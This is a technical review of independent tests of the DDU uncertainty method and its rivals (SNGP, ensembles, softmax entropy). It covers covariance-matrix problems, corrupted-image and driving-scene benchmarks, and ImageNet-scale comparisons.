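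The density score also differed slightly. DDU adds up the weighted densities of all the classes, while the copy used only the density of the most likely class. With ten equally common classes, the logarithm of the sum is lower than the logarithm of the largest density by at most log 10, or about 2.3. This difference is too small to matter, because log densities spread over thousands of units in the histograms that Mukhoti and colleagues published for a similar network trained on digits.

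The way the copy fitted its Gaussians is more suspicious. DDU calculates each mean and covariance directly in one pass through the training set. But according to the appendix of the 2022 study, the mixture of Gaussians for CIFAR-10 was trained for 100 epochs on 64 batches. At 128 images per batch, that is 8,192 images, or about 820 of the 5,000 in each class. An iterative fit on a fraction of the data could stop far from the values that a direct calculation would give. Postels and colleagues relied on public code for SNGP and DUQ but do not list any for DDU, so such an error would have been easier to miss. No published experiment has tested this explanation by refitting the Gaussians on the same network.

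An earlier density method from some of the same researchers had also done poorly, with an AUROC of 74 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute the low score to feature collapse, because that method did not constrain its network. But their own unconstrained Wide-ResNet scored 96.1, so something else in the training or fitting must have contributed.

These doubts apply more to DDU's own numbers than to the study's wider conclusion that feature density is a poor guide to errors. Two other density methods, MIR and DCU, detected house numbers well. DCU, which pretrains its network to recognize altered versions of the same picture, scored 99.2. But neither method ranked errors clearly better than softmax entropy on corrupted images. These results support the conclusion even if the copy of DDU was faulty, though they cannot show how far a working DDU would have fallen behind.

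The ensemble had ten members instead of five, which doubles the compute it needs and may improve its scores slightly. This difference affects any comparison between DDU and the ensemble, but not the finding that DDU did worse than the softmax entropy of a single network.

### Class covariances that have no inverse

A copy can also differ from the original in a step that the published method leaves out. DDU's density requires the inverse and determinant of each class's covariance matrix. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images, and a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features. Once the class mean is subtracted, 1,300 feature vectors sum to zero, so they span at most 1,299 dimensions. The covariance matrix therefore has zero variance in at least 749 directions, which makes its determinant zero and means it has no inverse.

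The same problem occurs with three points in a room. They always lie in a plane, so they contain no information about spread at right angles to it. A Gaussian fitted to them is flat, and any fourth point off the plane is infinitely far away under that Gaussian, even if it comes from the same source.

The fit is also poor within the dimensions that the images do span. If n images span n − 1 dimensions, each has the same squared distance from the class mean, (n − 1)²/n, which is about 1,298 here, so the model gives a typical training image the same density as an odd one. New images of the class almost always have some component in the empty directions, so the model gives them a much lower density than any training image. This particularly affects DDU, whose low-density cut-off comes from the training images and would therefore reject most new images of familiar classes. The problem does not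 show up in AUROC, because AUROC uses no cut-off.

The problem affects CIFAR-100 as well as ImageNet, because CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, fewer than the 640 features of a Wide-ResNet-28-10. The original CIFAR-100 results therefore also needed some remedy, although the algorithm that Mukhoti and colleagues printed uses the plain covariance matrix. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class, the original's matrices can have full rank, and so can those of the copy, which has 100 features. The problem therefore does not explain the copy's low score on CIFAR-10.

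One remedy is to add a small number ε to every entry on the matrix's diagonal, which raises the variance in every direction by ε and makes the matrix invertible. The choice of ε can determine whether the empty directions dominate the score or barely affect it. Suppose a new image lies 0.1 units away from the training images in the empty directions. This adds 0.01/ε to its squared distance, which is 100 million if ε is 10⁻¹⁰ but only 0.1 if ε is 0.1. The determinant also changes with ε. At 10⁻¹⁰, each empty direction adds about 11.5 to the log density, whereas a direction with a variance of 1 would add nothing, so classes with fewer images can have very different densities for reasons unrelated to the image being scored.

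Shrinkage replaces the matrix S with (1 − a)S + a·v·I, where I is the identity matrix, v is the average variance of the features, and a is a number between 0 and 1. It works like adding to the diagonal but adjusts to the scale of the features, so doubling all of them does not change the ranking. Someone still has to choose a, and the value that best fits the familiar features may not be the best for detecting foreign images, as Li and colleagues found when they blended covariance matrices towards the identity.

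Sharing one matrix among all the classes, as Mahalanobis scoring does, removes the shortage of images, since ImageNet has over a million in total, but it can make detection worse. For a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with foreign images from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues found an AUROC of 68.9 with a shared matrix and 83.1 with separate ones. They attribute the gain to the separate matrices. But the code had to repair those matrices before they could be inverted, and part of the gain may come from how it did so.

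Another remedy is to reduce the number of features. Principal component analysis, for example, keeps only the directions in which the training features vary most. This may discard directions that matter for detecting novelty, since unfamiliar images can differ from familiar ones in directions where the familiar ones hardly vary. Anomalib, a library for anomaly detection, combines remedies by reducing the features with principal component analysis or random selection and then adding 0.01 to the diagonal.

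DDU's released code appears to add a diagonal term and set its size automatically. Fortuna, an uncertainty library from Amazon, contains a version adapted from that code. The adapted version first tries ε = 0, then the smallest normal double-precision number, then 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻⁹ and so on up to 0.1. It keeps the first value for which the log densities at the class means are valid numbers, and uses that value for every class. This procedure checks only whether the calculation runs, not whether the density is sensible. Rounding errors can determine whether a matrix passes, so the same features may get a different ε in single and double precision. PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gmm* instead adds a fixed multiple of the identity to every class's matrix. Two people who each follow a reputable library can therefore test different versions of DDU under the same name. A change like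 this could explain the jump in DDU's ImageNet-O score between the 2021 and 2023 versions of the paper, but so could other changes to the test.

### Training scheme, architecture and prior

Even a correct copy leaves many choices open. Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, varied these choices one at a time in two deterministic uncertainty methods other than DDU. NatPN (Natural Posterior Network) learns a density over the features and uses it to estimate how much evidence supports a prediction. DUE (Deterministic Uncertainty Estimator) has a Gaussian-process output layer, like SNGP, but approximates the process with a small set of learned reference points.

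By default, Charpentier and colleagues trained the feature extractor as an ordinary classifier, then trained it further together with the uncertainty layer. The training sets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Camelyon (medical tissue images). They averaged results over five random seeds and measured accuracy, novelty detection and the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label. In the CIFAR-100 tables, the novelty score is averaged over five other datasets, including SVHN and photographs of celebrities.

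The training scheme made a large difference to NatPN, the density method. The experiments used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and compared training the uncertainty layer jointly with the feature extractor against training it alone on frozen features. Each scheme had three variants: unchanged, with an extra normalization layer, and with the last layer reset. Across these six combinations, NatPN's accuracy stayed between 71.1% and 72.0%, but its density-based novelty score ranged from 52.3 to 69.0. A tester who checks only accuracy could miss this difference of almost 17 points. Joint training was better on most measures, and separate learning rates for the feature extractor and the uncertainty layer also helped. DDU always fits its density to frozen features, but its Gaussians need no gradient training, so the advantage of joint training may not apply to it.

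Pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet also raised NatPN's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.5% without pretraining to 84.2%, and its density-based novelty score from 85.8 to 89.1. DUE's accuracy rose from 72.4% to 82.4% and its novelty score from 80.0 to 90.2. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that more and better pretraining data improve uncertainty estimates, but pretraining NatPN on all of CIFAR-100 lowered its novelty score from 85.8 to 76.9. A network pretrained on ImageNet has also seen a much wider range of pictures, so comparing methods would be unfair if only one had this advantage.

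Replacing an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 raised NatPN's accuracy from 80.3% to 84.2% and its novelty score from 81.8 to 89.1, while DUE's novelty score rose by only about two points. With Swin-T, a small transformer, NatPN reached 88.0% accuracy and a novelty score of 90.2. If DDU responds similarly, the confusion between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 in the 2022 study could explain several points of its lost AUROC, but not 28. More features generally improved accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images, especially for NatPN, but too many made training numerically unstable and worsened novelty detection.

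The study's most important result for DDU comes from Charpentier and colleagues' comparison of networks with no constraint against feature collapse, with residual connections only, and with the full two-sided condition. The constraints reduced feature collapse, mostly through the residual connections. The constraints also improved novelty detection on simple tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or Camelyon, and they made the classifiers worse at labelling shifted images. An alternative constraint, which forces the network to reconstruct its input, did not prevent collapse and helped only on simple data.

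The proposed reason is that a constrained network has to keep details that are irrelevant to the label. A classifier trained on MNIST and then shown coloured digits should ignore the colour. If the constraint makes it represent colour anyway, the coloured digits are easier to detect as unusual but harder to classify. The original DDU experiments did not measure this loss of accuracy. Mukhoti and colleagues report almost identical accuracy on CIFAR-10 with and without spectral normalization (95.97% and 95.98%), but only on clean images. Their results are consistent with the finding that residual connections matter more than spectral normalization.

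The prior, meaning what the model assumes before seeing data, mattered least. Charpentier and colleagues varied the strength of a term that favours uncertain predictions and the weight of the default prediction for NatPN, and tried three kernels for DUE. The effects were small, except that making the NatPN term too strong did more damage on datasets with few labelling errors. A tester with limited time should therefore focus on the training scheme and architecture.

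### Tuning the competing methods fairly

Postels and colleagues chose each method's settings by its validation loss, which measures how well the model predicts the labels of familiar images. This avoids tuning on the foreign test images, but the loss does not measure the quality of DDU's density. Choosing settings this way can also remove the part of a method that detects novelty. For DUQ, the gradient penalty weight with the best validation loss was zero, so the rebuilt DUQ had no protection against feature collapse, which may be why it lost nine points on SVHN.

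In a test on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees, they also varied the strength of each method's constraint. For DDU, they found only a weak relation between constraint strength and error ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.43. This is weak evidence that careful tuning would not have helped DDU in a residual network, because the network tested was a small multilayer perceptron and the description mentions no residual connections. Without those connections, spectral normalization supplies no lower bound.

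Equal tuning means giving every method the same number of trials, the same training data and the same criterion. The 2022 study trained SNGP with stochastic gradient descent but DDU and the softmax baseline with Adam, so some of the difference between SNGP and the other two may come from the optimizer. DDU and softmax entropy can be compared more simply by computing both scores from the same trained network, so that the predictions and errors are identical and only the scores differ. Mukhoti and colleagues did this with their spectrally normalized Wide-ResNet, where entropy scored 94.1 on SVHN and density scored 97.9.

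### A checklist for an independent test

1. Match the published accuracy with the same architecture before measuring any uncertainty. For DDU on CIFAR-10, the target is about 94.9% with a ResNet-50 or 96.0% with a Wide-ResNet-28-10.
2. Reproduce at least one published novelty score, such as 94.8 on SVHN with the ResNet-50. If accuracy matches but this score does not, look for the fault in the features or the Gaussians.
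3. Report the number of features, the number of images per class, the numerical precision and the value of ε or its equivalent. Repeat the test with a few other values to see whether the ranking of the methods changes.
4. Tune the competing methods with equal effort and never on the foreign or corrupted test images. Give the ensemble's members the same architecture and training as the single network, including spectral normalization if DDU has it.
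5. Train with at least five random seeds and report the spread. With the standard deviation of 7.3 points in the rebuilt DDU, an average over five runs still has a standard error of about 3.3 points, too large to settle a close comparison.

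## Testing on gradually corrupted images and driving scenes

A test with graded shift degrades the images in steps and checks whether uncertainty rises as errors increase. Deep ensembles became the standard to beat in such tests after Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) published the benchmark *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, two years before DDU appeared. That benchmark focused mainly on calibration under shift, while later tests of feature density mostly measured how well uncertainty ranked errors above correct predictions, so the two kinds of test measure different properties of DDU.

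### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues trained 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ones on ImageNet. They tested each on 80 corrupted versions of its test set, covering 16 types of corruption at five severities. The comparison included an ordinary softmax classifier, temperature scaling, an ensemble of ten networks and MC dropout with 128 passes per image. For CIFAR-10 it also included stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Two variants reduced computation by applying dropout or SVI only to the last layer. Ovadia and colleagues left out methods that model the density of the inputs, because these rest on different assumptions and would have been difficult to compare fairly.

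Temperature scaling matters most for DDU. After training, the developer picks the temperature at which the probabilities best fit a held-out set of clean images. If the logits of two classes differ by 4, the more likely class has a probability of 98% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at a temperature of 2. If the network is right on 88% of the clean images with this gap, a temperature of 2 calibrates it. On blurred images with the same gap, the network may be right only 60% of the time, but its probability is still 88% because the temperature was fitted to clean images and does not change with blur.

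The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Each method has one result for every combination of corruption type and severity, and the columns show the quartiles of those results. The lower quartile roughly represents mild shift and the upper quartile severe shift.

| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
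| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| MC dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| SVI | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| Ten-network ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

At the lower quartile, temperature scaling is better calibrated than the ensemble. By the upper quartile, its error has grown eightfold, to an average gap of 18 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, compared with 11 points for the ensemble. Its good calibration on clean images therefore does not predict its calibration on badly corrupted ones. Temperature scaling still beats no scaling in every column, so it remains worth doing.

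The ensemble's advantage was larger on ImageNet, where the median ECE was 0.102 for ordinary softmax, 0.072 with temperature scaling and 0.032 for the ensemble. The ensemble's upper-quartile ECE was only 0.053. To check whether the ensemble did better only because it has more weights, Ovadia and colleagues trained single CIFAR-10 networks with twice as many filters. These wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated under medium to strong shift. Ensembles kept improving slightly up to 50 networks, but five networks gave most of the gain.

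Ensembles were not always best. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, SVI had the lowest accuracy on clean images but the best Brier score under strong shift. In a test on predicting ad clicks, where the shift replaced categories in the data with random ones, MC dropout had the lowest median ECE, at 0.085, against 0.100 for the ensemble. Temperature scaling reached 0.113, worse than the unscaled network's 0.097, so fitting the temperature on unshifted data had made calibration worse. Ovadia and colleagues also warn that the methods ranked differently on digits than on the other datasets, so results from any test on rotated digits may not hold on other data.

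Two of their smaller results bear on the deterministic methods. When they tested the CIFAR-10 networks on images of house numbers, temperature scaling gave the highest entropy of all the methods, but the ensemble was better calibrated on badly corrupted images. High uncertainty on images from another dataset therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on corrupted ones. They also tried a Gaussian process as the last layer on CIFAR-10. It did no better than last-layer dropout or last-layer SVI, which both did worse than ordinary softmax under shift. This suggests that changing the output layer alone achieves little, though it doesn't test SNGP, which also constrains the feature extractor.

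*Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* by van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof (2025) found the same pattern outside image classification. It compared ensembles with deep Gaussian processes, which stack several Gaussian processes in layers, on tasks including recognizing seizures in one-second brain recordings and predicting a property of protein structures. One variant of the deep Gaussian process was well calibrated on familiar data, but the ensembles held up better in both accuracy and calibration after artificial changes to the input features.

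### What density can do for DDU's probabilities

DDU's class probabilities come from a softmax with a temperature fitted on clean images, so they also have this weakness, and its feature density cannot correct them. But SNGP's variance can flatten the probabilities for corrupted images.

Users can use DDU's density only to decide when to disregard a softmax probability. Disregarding the softmax when density is low would leave well-calibrated predictions if density were low exactly where the probabilities are inflated. But if density is low for every snowy photograph, the system has no usable probability for a ship in snow that it recognizes correctly. And if density stays high for a blurred cat that the network classifies as a dog, the user still accepts the inflated probability. The rule therefore works only to the extent that low density coincides with errors, which the main independent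 test was designed to measure.

### Error ranking on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C

Postels and colleagues released their test in 2021 and published a much revised version in 2022. For the published version, they trained each classifier five times and tested it on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C at all five severities.

| Method | Error AUROC on CIFAR-10-C | rAULC on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
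| DDU | 0.673 | 0.441 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.708 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.766 |
| Ten-network ensemble | 0.850 | 0.833 |

Given one wrong and one right prediction, DDU's density ranks the wrong one as more certain 33% of the time, compared with 22% for softmax entropy and 15% for the ensemble. DDU thus makes about 50% more ranking mistakes than softmax entropy, which requires no extra computation, and more than twice as many as the ensemble. The rebuilt DDU and the softmax network had almost the same accuracy on clean images, so a difference in the number of wrong predictions is unlikely to explain the gap. A mistake in rebuilding DDU might explain part of it.

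SNGP is the only deterministic method whose result supports the hope of matching an ensemble's quality with little compute. It closes three quarters of the gap between softmax entropy and the ensemble in AUROC, and slightly less than half in rAULC. Its network was also about two points more accurate than the softmax network on clean images, so some of its lead may come from having different errors to rank. Postels and colleagues rate only SNGP as well calibrated in a summary table of six deterministic methods, using the term to cover error ranking.

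The way they scored two of the methods affects the comparison. They judged DDU by its density alone, although a DDU network also supplies softmax entropy. A developer who wants to find errors could use that entropy instead, and would probably do about as well as the softmax baseline. The low score is therefore evidence only against using density to find errors. They scored the ensemble by mutual information, and it still came first. Its predictive entropy, which also reflects ambiguity, might have done even better.

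Postels and colleagues plotted accuracy and rAULC against severity for each type of corruption, because an average over severities could hide a method that fails only on the worst images. Accuracy fell similarly for all the methods. The deterministic methods, especially those based on density, ranked errors worse across the severities on both CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. The problem is therefore not limited to heavy corruption, though the study gives no number for how fast the gap grows. The plots are also a stricter test than a pooled average, because a method gains little from merely detecting corruption when severity is fixed.

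### The earlier tests with rotation and noise

The 2021 version used simpler shifts. Postels and colleagues rotated handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST images of clothing in steps of 20 degrees, up to 180. They also added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images and images of house numbers in five steps. The table gives the rAULC averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Rotated digits | Rotated clothing | CIFAR-10 with noise | House numbers with noise |
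|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.541 | 0.071 | 0.434 | 0.842 |
| DDU | 0.383 | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.677 |
| SNGP | 0.589 | 0.347 | 0.646 | 0.845 |
| MC dropout | 0.592 | 0.484 | 0.655 | 0.822 |
| Ten-network ensemble | 0.594 | 0.243 | 0.606 | 0.847 |

DDU trails softmax entropy in three of the four columns, but the evidence is stronger in some than in others. On noisy CIFAR-10, the gap of 0.091 is smaller than either method's standard deviation over the five runs (0.174 for softmax entropy and 0.109 for DDU). On noisy house numbers, the gap is larger and the softmax results barely varied from run to run.

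Rotated clothing was an exception. DDU beat both softmax entropy and the ensemble there, and softmax entropy was hardly better than a random order. MIR, another density method, also did well on the simple datasets. It had the best result of all on rotated digits, at 0.724, and nearly matched MC dropout on clothing, but it fell well behind softmax entropy on house numbers. Density can therefore rank errors on some data, but it was not reliable across these four tests.

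The digits are a slightly unfair test at large angles, because a 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9. If a network classifies it as a 9, the test counts that as an error, but we shouldn't expect any uncertainty score to catch it. Turning an image of a coat upside down doesn't create this ambiguity.

The strength of the regularization affected MIR's results on the rotated digits but, as with DDU, made no clear difference to SNGP.

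### From single labels to street scenes

Errors in street scenes matter more in practice than novelty on a small test set of animals and vehicles. In these scenes, the light and weather change while the objects stay the same. To handle such scenes, Postels and colleagues extended the methods to semantic segmentation. They used a dilated residual network, whose filters skip neighbouring positions to cover a wider area without losing resolution. The network turns a picture into a coarse grid with a feature vector at each location. A final layer converts each vector into logits, and interpolation then enlarges the grid to the size of the picture.

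SNGP transfers easily, because the same Gaussian-process layer can replace the final layer at every location. Density estimation needs more changes. In the procedure described for MIR, each location has 1,024 features, which principal component analysis reduces to 32. The researchers then fitted a mixture of Gaussians to 100,000 feature vectors drawn at random from the training images. They used the same mixture at every location, so a patch of road gets the same density wherever it appears. Interpolating the log densities between locations gives an uncertainty for every pixel.

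The number of Gaussians in this procedure is uncertain. The main text of the 2021 version gives 20, one for each class, but the appendix gives 10 in both versions. With 10, some classes would have to share a Gaussian, and the density would describe them less precisely.

Interpolation may also put density at a disadvantage to softmax entropy along the edges of objects, where segmentation networks make many of their errors. Suppose one location is clearly road and the next is clearly car. Somewhere between them the interpolated logits of the two classes are equal, so softmax entropy is high at the edge. If both locations have high feature density, the interpolated density is also high everywhere between them, so it doesn't mark the edge as uncertain.

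### Cityscapes-C and CARLA-C

Cityscapes contains photographs taken from a car in city streets, and Cityscapes-C applies the 15 standard corruptions to them. With misclassified pixels as the positives, the error AUROC was 0.731 for DDU and 0.815 for softmax entropy. This means that when a misclassified pixel was paired with a correctly classified one, DDU ranked the two in the wrong order 27% of the time and softmax entropy about 19%. Softmax entropy also did better on CIFAR-10-C, by a somewhat larger margin.

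The researchers built CARLA-C using CARLA, a driving simulator. For training, they recorded 32 drives in each of four simulated towns, with 500 frames per drive and the sun directly overhead. For testing, they used 36 sun positions, lowering the sun from 90 degrees to 15 in steps of 5, and then to 5 degrees below the horizon in steps of 1, because the scene changes fastest around dusk. In a separate series, they increased the rain, which also changes the clouds and the road's wetness and reflections. The car followed the same route past the same objects each time. Simulated images are less realistic than camera images, but they isolate the shift in a way that real drives cannot, because traffic is never the same on two real drives.

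On CARLA-C, DDU had an error AUROC of 0.467 and an rAULC of −0.038. An AUROC below 0.5 means that a correctly classified pixel is more likely than a misclassified one to get the higher uncertainty. A negative rAULC means that the pixels to which DDU assigns the lowest uncertainty are, averaged over all cut-offs, less accurate than the same number of pixels picked at random. Reversing DDU's ranking would raise the AUROC only to 0.533. Both figures are close to chance, and each method had three training runs, so the results are better evidence that DDU's density carried almost no information about errors than that it was systematically misleading.

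The other methods scored almost the same. SNGP reached 0.853 and softmax entropy 0.854, so SNGP did not beat softmax entropy on CARLA-C, contrary to the study's summary. The ensemble's lead over softmax entropy was 0.068 on CIFAR-10-C but nearly disappeared on CARLA-C, and softmax entropy had the best rAULC of any method. Neither the ensemble of ten networks nor SNGP's Gaussian-process layer was clearly better at finding misclassified pixels in these scenes than softmax entropy, which needs no extra networks or layers.

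### Wrong frames and wrong pixels

Softmax entropy scored far worse in the 2021 version of the same driving test. Postels and colleagues averaged the uncertainty over each frame's pixels and checked whether frames with lower pixel accuracy had higher averages. As the sun went down, the rAULC was 0.912 for MC dropout, 0.725 for MIR, 0.667 for SNGP and 0.259 for softmax entropy. In the rain, MC dropout again came first and softmax entropy last. That version did not include DDU or ensembles.

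For the 2022 version, the researchers scored each pixel separately, and softmax entropy moved from last place to first by rAULC. The change in scoring is the most likely cause, though they also doubled the height and width of the images. The example images suggest how both results can hold. When the sun is just below the horizon, all the networks label most of the sky as a building. The softmax network is the most confident in this mistake and is uncertain only near the edges of objects, so its average uncertainty stays low for a frame it labels very badly. In scenes with milder shift, more of the errors may lie along edges, where softmax entropy is high.

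A method can also raise its frame score without getting better at finding errors. Accuracy falls as the scene darkens, so a method that only detects darkness will rank a bright frame and a dark one correctly. The frame test therefore partly measures novelty detection, at which deterministic methods are strong.

Whole-frame uncertainty scores can help determine when a car should return control to the driver. MC dropout performed best for this in the 2021 results, while SNGP and MIR need less computation and still improve on softmax entropy. A mapping system that discards doubtful patches needs pixel scores, and the 2022 results give little reason to replace softmax entropy for that use. A claim that a method "works under shift" in driving scenes is therefore too vague unless it specifies whether it refers to whole-frame or pixel scores.

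### A second test with a working copy of DDU

Another group tested DDU on shifted digits while introducing a method of its own. Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, proposed NUQ, which also works on the features of a single trained network. Instead of fitting one Gaussian to each class, it lets nearby training images vote on the label. The estimated probability of class c for an image with features z is

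p(c|z) = Σ K(z − zᵢ) · [yᵢ = c] / Σ K(z − zᵢ), summed over the training images i,

where the kernel K gives more weight to closer images and [yᵢ = c] is 1 if image i belongs to class c and 0 otherwise. NUQ's epistemic uncertainty is proportional to the square root of σ²/p(z). Here p(z) is the density of the features, and σ² is the largest value of p(c|z)(1 − p(c|z)) over the classes, which is high when the neighbours disagree about the label. Low density raises this score, as in DDU, but so does disagreement among the neighbours.

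They used the original developers' DDU code for the comparison. Their copy passes the check that Postels and colleagues' 2022 copy failed. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, it detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.896, slightly above the 0.873 that Mukhoti and colleagues reported.

The test used a small network with three convolutional layers that classified 99% of ordinary digits correctly. The researchers rotated 10,000 test digits by random angles between 30 and 45 degrees, sorted them from most to least certain, and plotted accuracy as they included progressively less certain digits. NUQ ranked the errors distinctly better than DDU and about as well as an ensemble, so DDU also trailed the ensemble. The curves come without numbers, and the text does not compare DDU with softmax entropy, so this test neither confirms nor contradicts DDU's most damaging result on CIFAR-10-C.

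Kotelevskii and colleagues then mixed the same rotated digits with house numbers and tested how well each method separated the two. DDU and NUQ did so almost perfectly, and the ensemble did worse. DDU therefore beat the ensemble at detecting foreign images but lost to it at ranking errors on the same digits. A faulty reimplementation of DDU cannot easily explain this reversal, because a broken density estimate would have failed at both tasks.

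The test has several weaknesses. Its designers were promoting a competing method. It covers one narrow band of angles instead of a graded series, and it uses digits, on which Ovadia and colleagues found an unusual ranking of methods. Also, no residual connections, which DDU needs, appear in the description of the network.

Kotelevskii and colleagues also tested error ranking on text without any shift, measuring how well each method chose which predictions to withhold. With little training data, DDU was substantially worse than the network's highest softmax probability on two tasks, recognizing paraphrases and judging whether sentences are grammatical. On a third task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, it did about as well as NUQ and better than softmax when data were scarcest. The researchers blame DDU's poor results on its assumption that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. A shortage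 of examples may also be a cause, since one per cent of the grammar dataset is about 86 sentences, which is very few for fitting DDU's covariance matrices.

### Shifts that do not cause errors

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, point out that equally large shifts can do very different amounts of harm, whereas graded tests usually assume that more shift means more errors. They name SNGP among the methods that can give misleading uncertainty estimates as a result. Their example is a classifier with one input and two classes. If all the training points lie near the boundary between the classes, the classifier learns where the boundary is and does well even on points far out on either side. If all the training points lie at the two extremes, they don't show where the boundary is, and the classifier makes errors in the middle. Uncertainty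 based on distance from the training data is high in both cases, although the classifier makes errors only in the second.

The image tests probably include both harmless and harmful shifts. Brightening a photograph moves it away from the training images but often leaves the object easy to recognize, whereas heavy blur can remove the details that separate a cat from a dog. A score based only on distance or density does not show which of these has happened. SNGP combines distance with the evidence for each class, and it ranked errors better than softmax entropy on CIFAR-10-C, so distance can help when it is not the only signal. Slavutsky and Blei propose making the range of plausible network weights depend on the new input as well as the training data. They train the model on small random subsets of the training set, which imitate shifts, so that it can learn which changes in the inputs tend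 to make its predictions worse.

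## Testing at ImageNet scale

Most of the tests described so far used small images in ten or a hundred classes. ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes, and a method that works on CIFAR-10 may fail there. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) reimplemented nineteen uncertainty methods and ran all of them on ImageNet except DUQ, which had memory and stability problems.

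Every method started from the same pretrained ResNet-50 and trained for another 50 epochs. The plain softmax network reached 78.5% accuracy. For each method, the researchers used an automatic search to try ten settings of the learning rate and weight decay, then ran the best one with five random seeds. They tuned the methods more evenly than the 2022 study by Postels and colleagues, which trained SNGP and DDU with different optimizers. The whole project took 1.5 years of computing on one graphics processor, and the code and training logs are public.

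### Detecting mildly corrupted photographs

For the novelty test, Mucsányi and colleagues mixed clean validation images with an equal number of ImageNet-C images, using every corruption type at severity two. All the corrupted images count as positives, as in the CIFAR-10-C curves of Mukhoti and colleagues. Severity two is the second-mildest level, but it lowers accuracy by 27%.

DDU came last, with an AUROC of 0.675. The plain softmax network, the ensembles, SNGP, and a network with SNGP's Gaussian-process layer but no spectral normalization all scored higher. This ranking is more damaging than the score itself. A score of 0.675 is not alarming for mild corruption, since the original CIFAR-10-C plots also needed a scale starting at 0.60. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, however, Mukhoti and colleagues had found density ahead of both softmax entropy and SNGP with all four of their architectures.

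In earlier independent tests, density's main weakness was as a guide to errors. Kotelevskii and colleagues found that DDU beat an ensemble at telling house numbers from digits. In the ImageNet test, density did badly at novelty detection, the task DDU's developers designed it for. However, the novel images were damaged pictures of familiar classes, so the result does not show how DDU would handle unfamiliar classes at this scale.

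Several of the competing methods, including SNGP, MC dropout and deep ensembles, produce a distribution over class probabilities instead of a single set. The best of this group at detecting corruption was the shallow ensemble, a network with one shared feature extractor and several output layers. Like DDU, it saves computation by running the most compute-intensive layers only once per image.

Mahalanobis scoring, the method most similar to DDU, came first, but it used input perturbations, scores from several layers, and tuning on a mixture of clean and corrupted images, none of which DDU uses. The corrupted images used for tuning had severity two, the same as the test images. At severity three, both the deep and the shallow ensemble did better than Mahalanobis scoring, and at severities four and five it fell below the plain network. All the methods detected heavier corruption more easily,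 but Mahalanobis scoring improved the least. Its first place is therefore weak evidence that feature distances can detect a corruption that the developer did not anticipate.

An earlier version of the benchmark attributed the success of Mahalanobis scoring on CIFAR-10 to input perturbation, while the final version attributes it to training on corrupted images. Neither version includes an experiment that separates the two effects.

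### Reasons to doubt DDU's last place

The benchmark does not repeat any of the novelty tests from the original DDU work, such as CIFAR-10 against SVHN or ImageNet against ImageNet-O, so it is hard to tell whether its version of DDU works as well as the original, which beat softmax entropy on ImageNet-O.

The most likely fault is in the Gaussians. With a ResNet-50, ImageNet has too few images per class for DDU's covariance matrices to be invertible, and the benchmark's description of DDU gives the plain formula without a fix. A poorly chosen fix could produce a low score. But anyone who applies DDU to ImageNet has the same shortage of images, so such a failure would also count against the method in practice.

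The feature extractor also differs from the original. The pretrained network was an ordinary ResNet-50, so spectral normalization could shape the features only during the last 50 epochs. The description doesn't mention DDU's averaging shortcut or its modified activation function either. These differences may matter less than they seem, because Mukhoti and colleagues' unconstrained Wide-ResNet still detected house numbers well.

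The choice of settings may also have put DDU at a disadvantage. The search over learning rate and weight decay selected the settings that ranked errors best on validation images, which may not be the ones that give the best density. The other methods were tuned the same way, but most of them use related scores for errors and novelty, while DDU uses different ones.

Methods that output a distribution had a further advantage. Mucsányi and colleagues computed up to fourteen uncertainty scores for each of these methods, including predictive entropy and mutual information, and reported the best one for each task. DDU had only its density score for detecting novelty. This advantage does not fully explain the ranking. When the researchers restricted the shallow ensemble to mutual information, its performance at detecting novelty dropped to the level of the plain network, which still beat DDU.

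The deep ensemble did better than DDU, even though it was probably at a disadvantage too. An ensemble's members normally start from different random weights, but the benchmark's training procedure starts every network from the same pretrained checkpoint. If that includes the ensemble's members, they would disagree less than usual.

### Separate scores for novelty and ambiguity

DDU measures novelty from the features and ambiguity from the softmax, whereas an ensemble measures both by splitting its predictive entropy. Mucsányi and colleagues tested whether this split separates the two sources of uncertainty. On ImageNet, the two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all twelve methods that output a distribution. A rank correlation of 1 means two scores put the images in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

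Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, so the network has less data on them. The researchers estimated this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45, so most of the overlap comes from the methods. Mutual information was also often not the best score for detecting corruption. With the Gaussian-process layer, average entropy did clearly better, even though mutual information is the part that should grow with distance from the training data.

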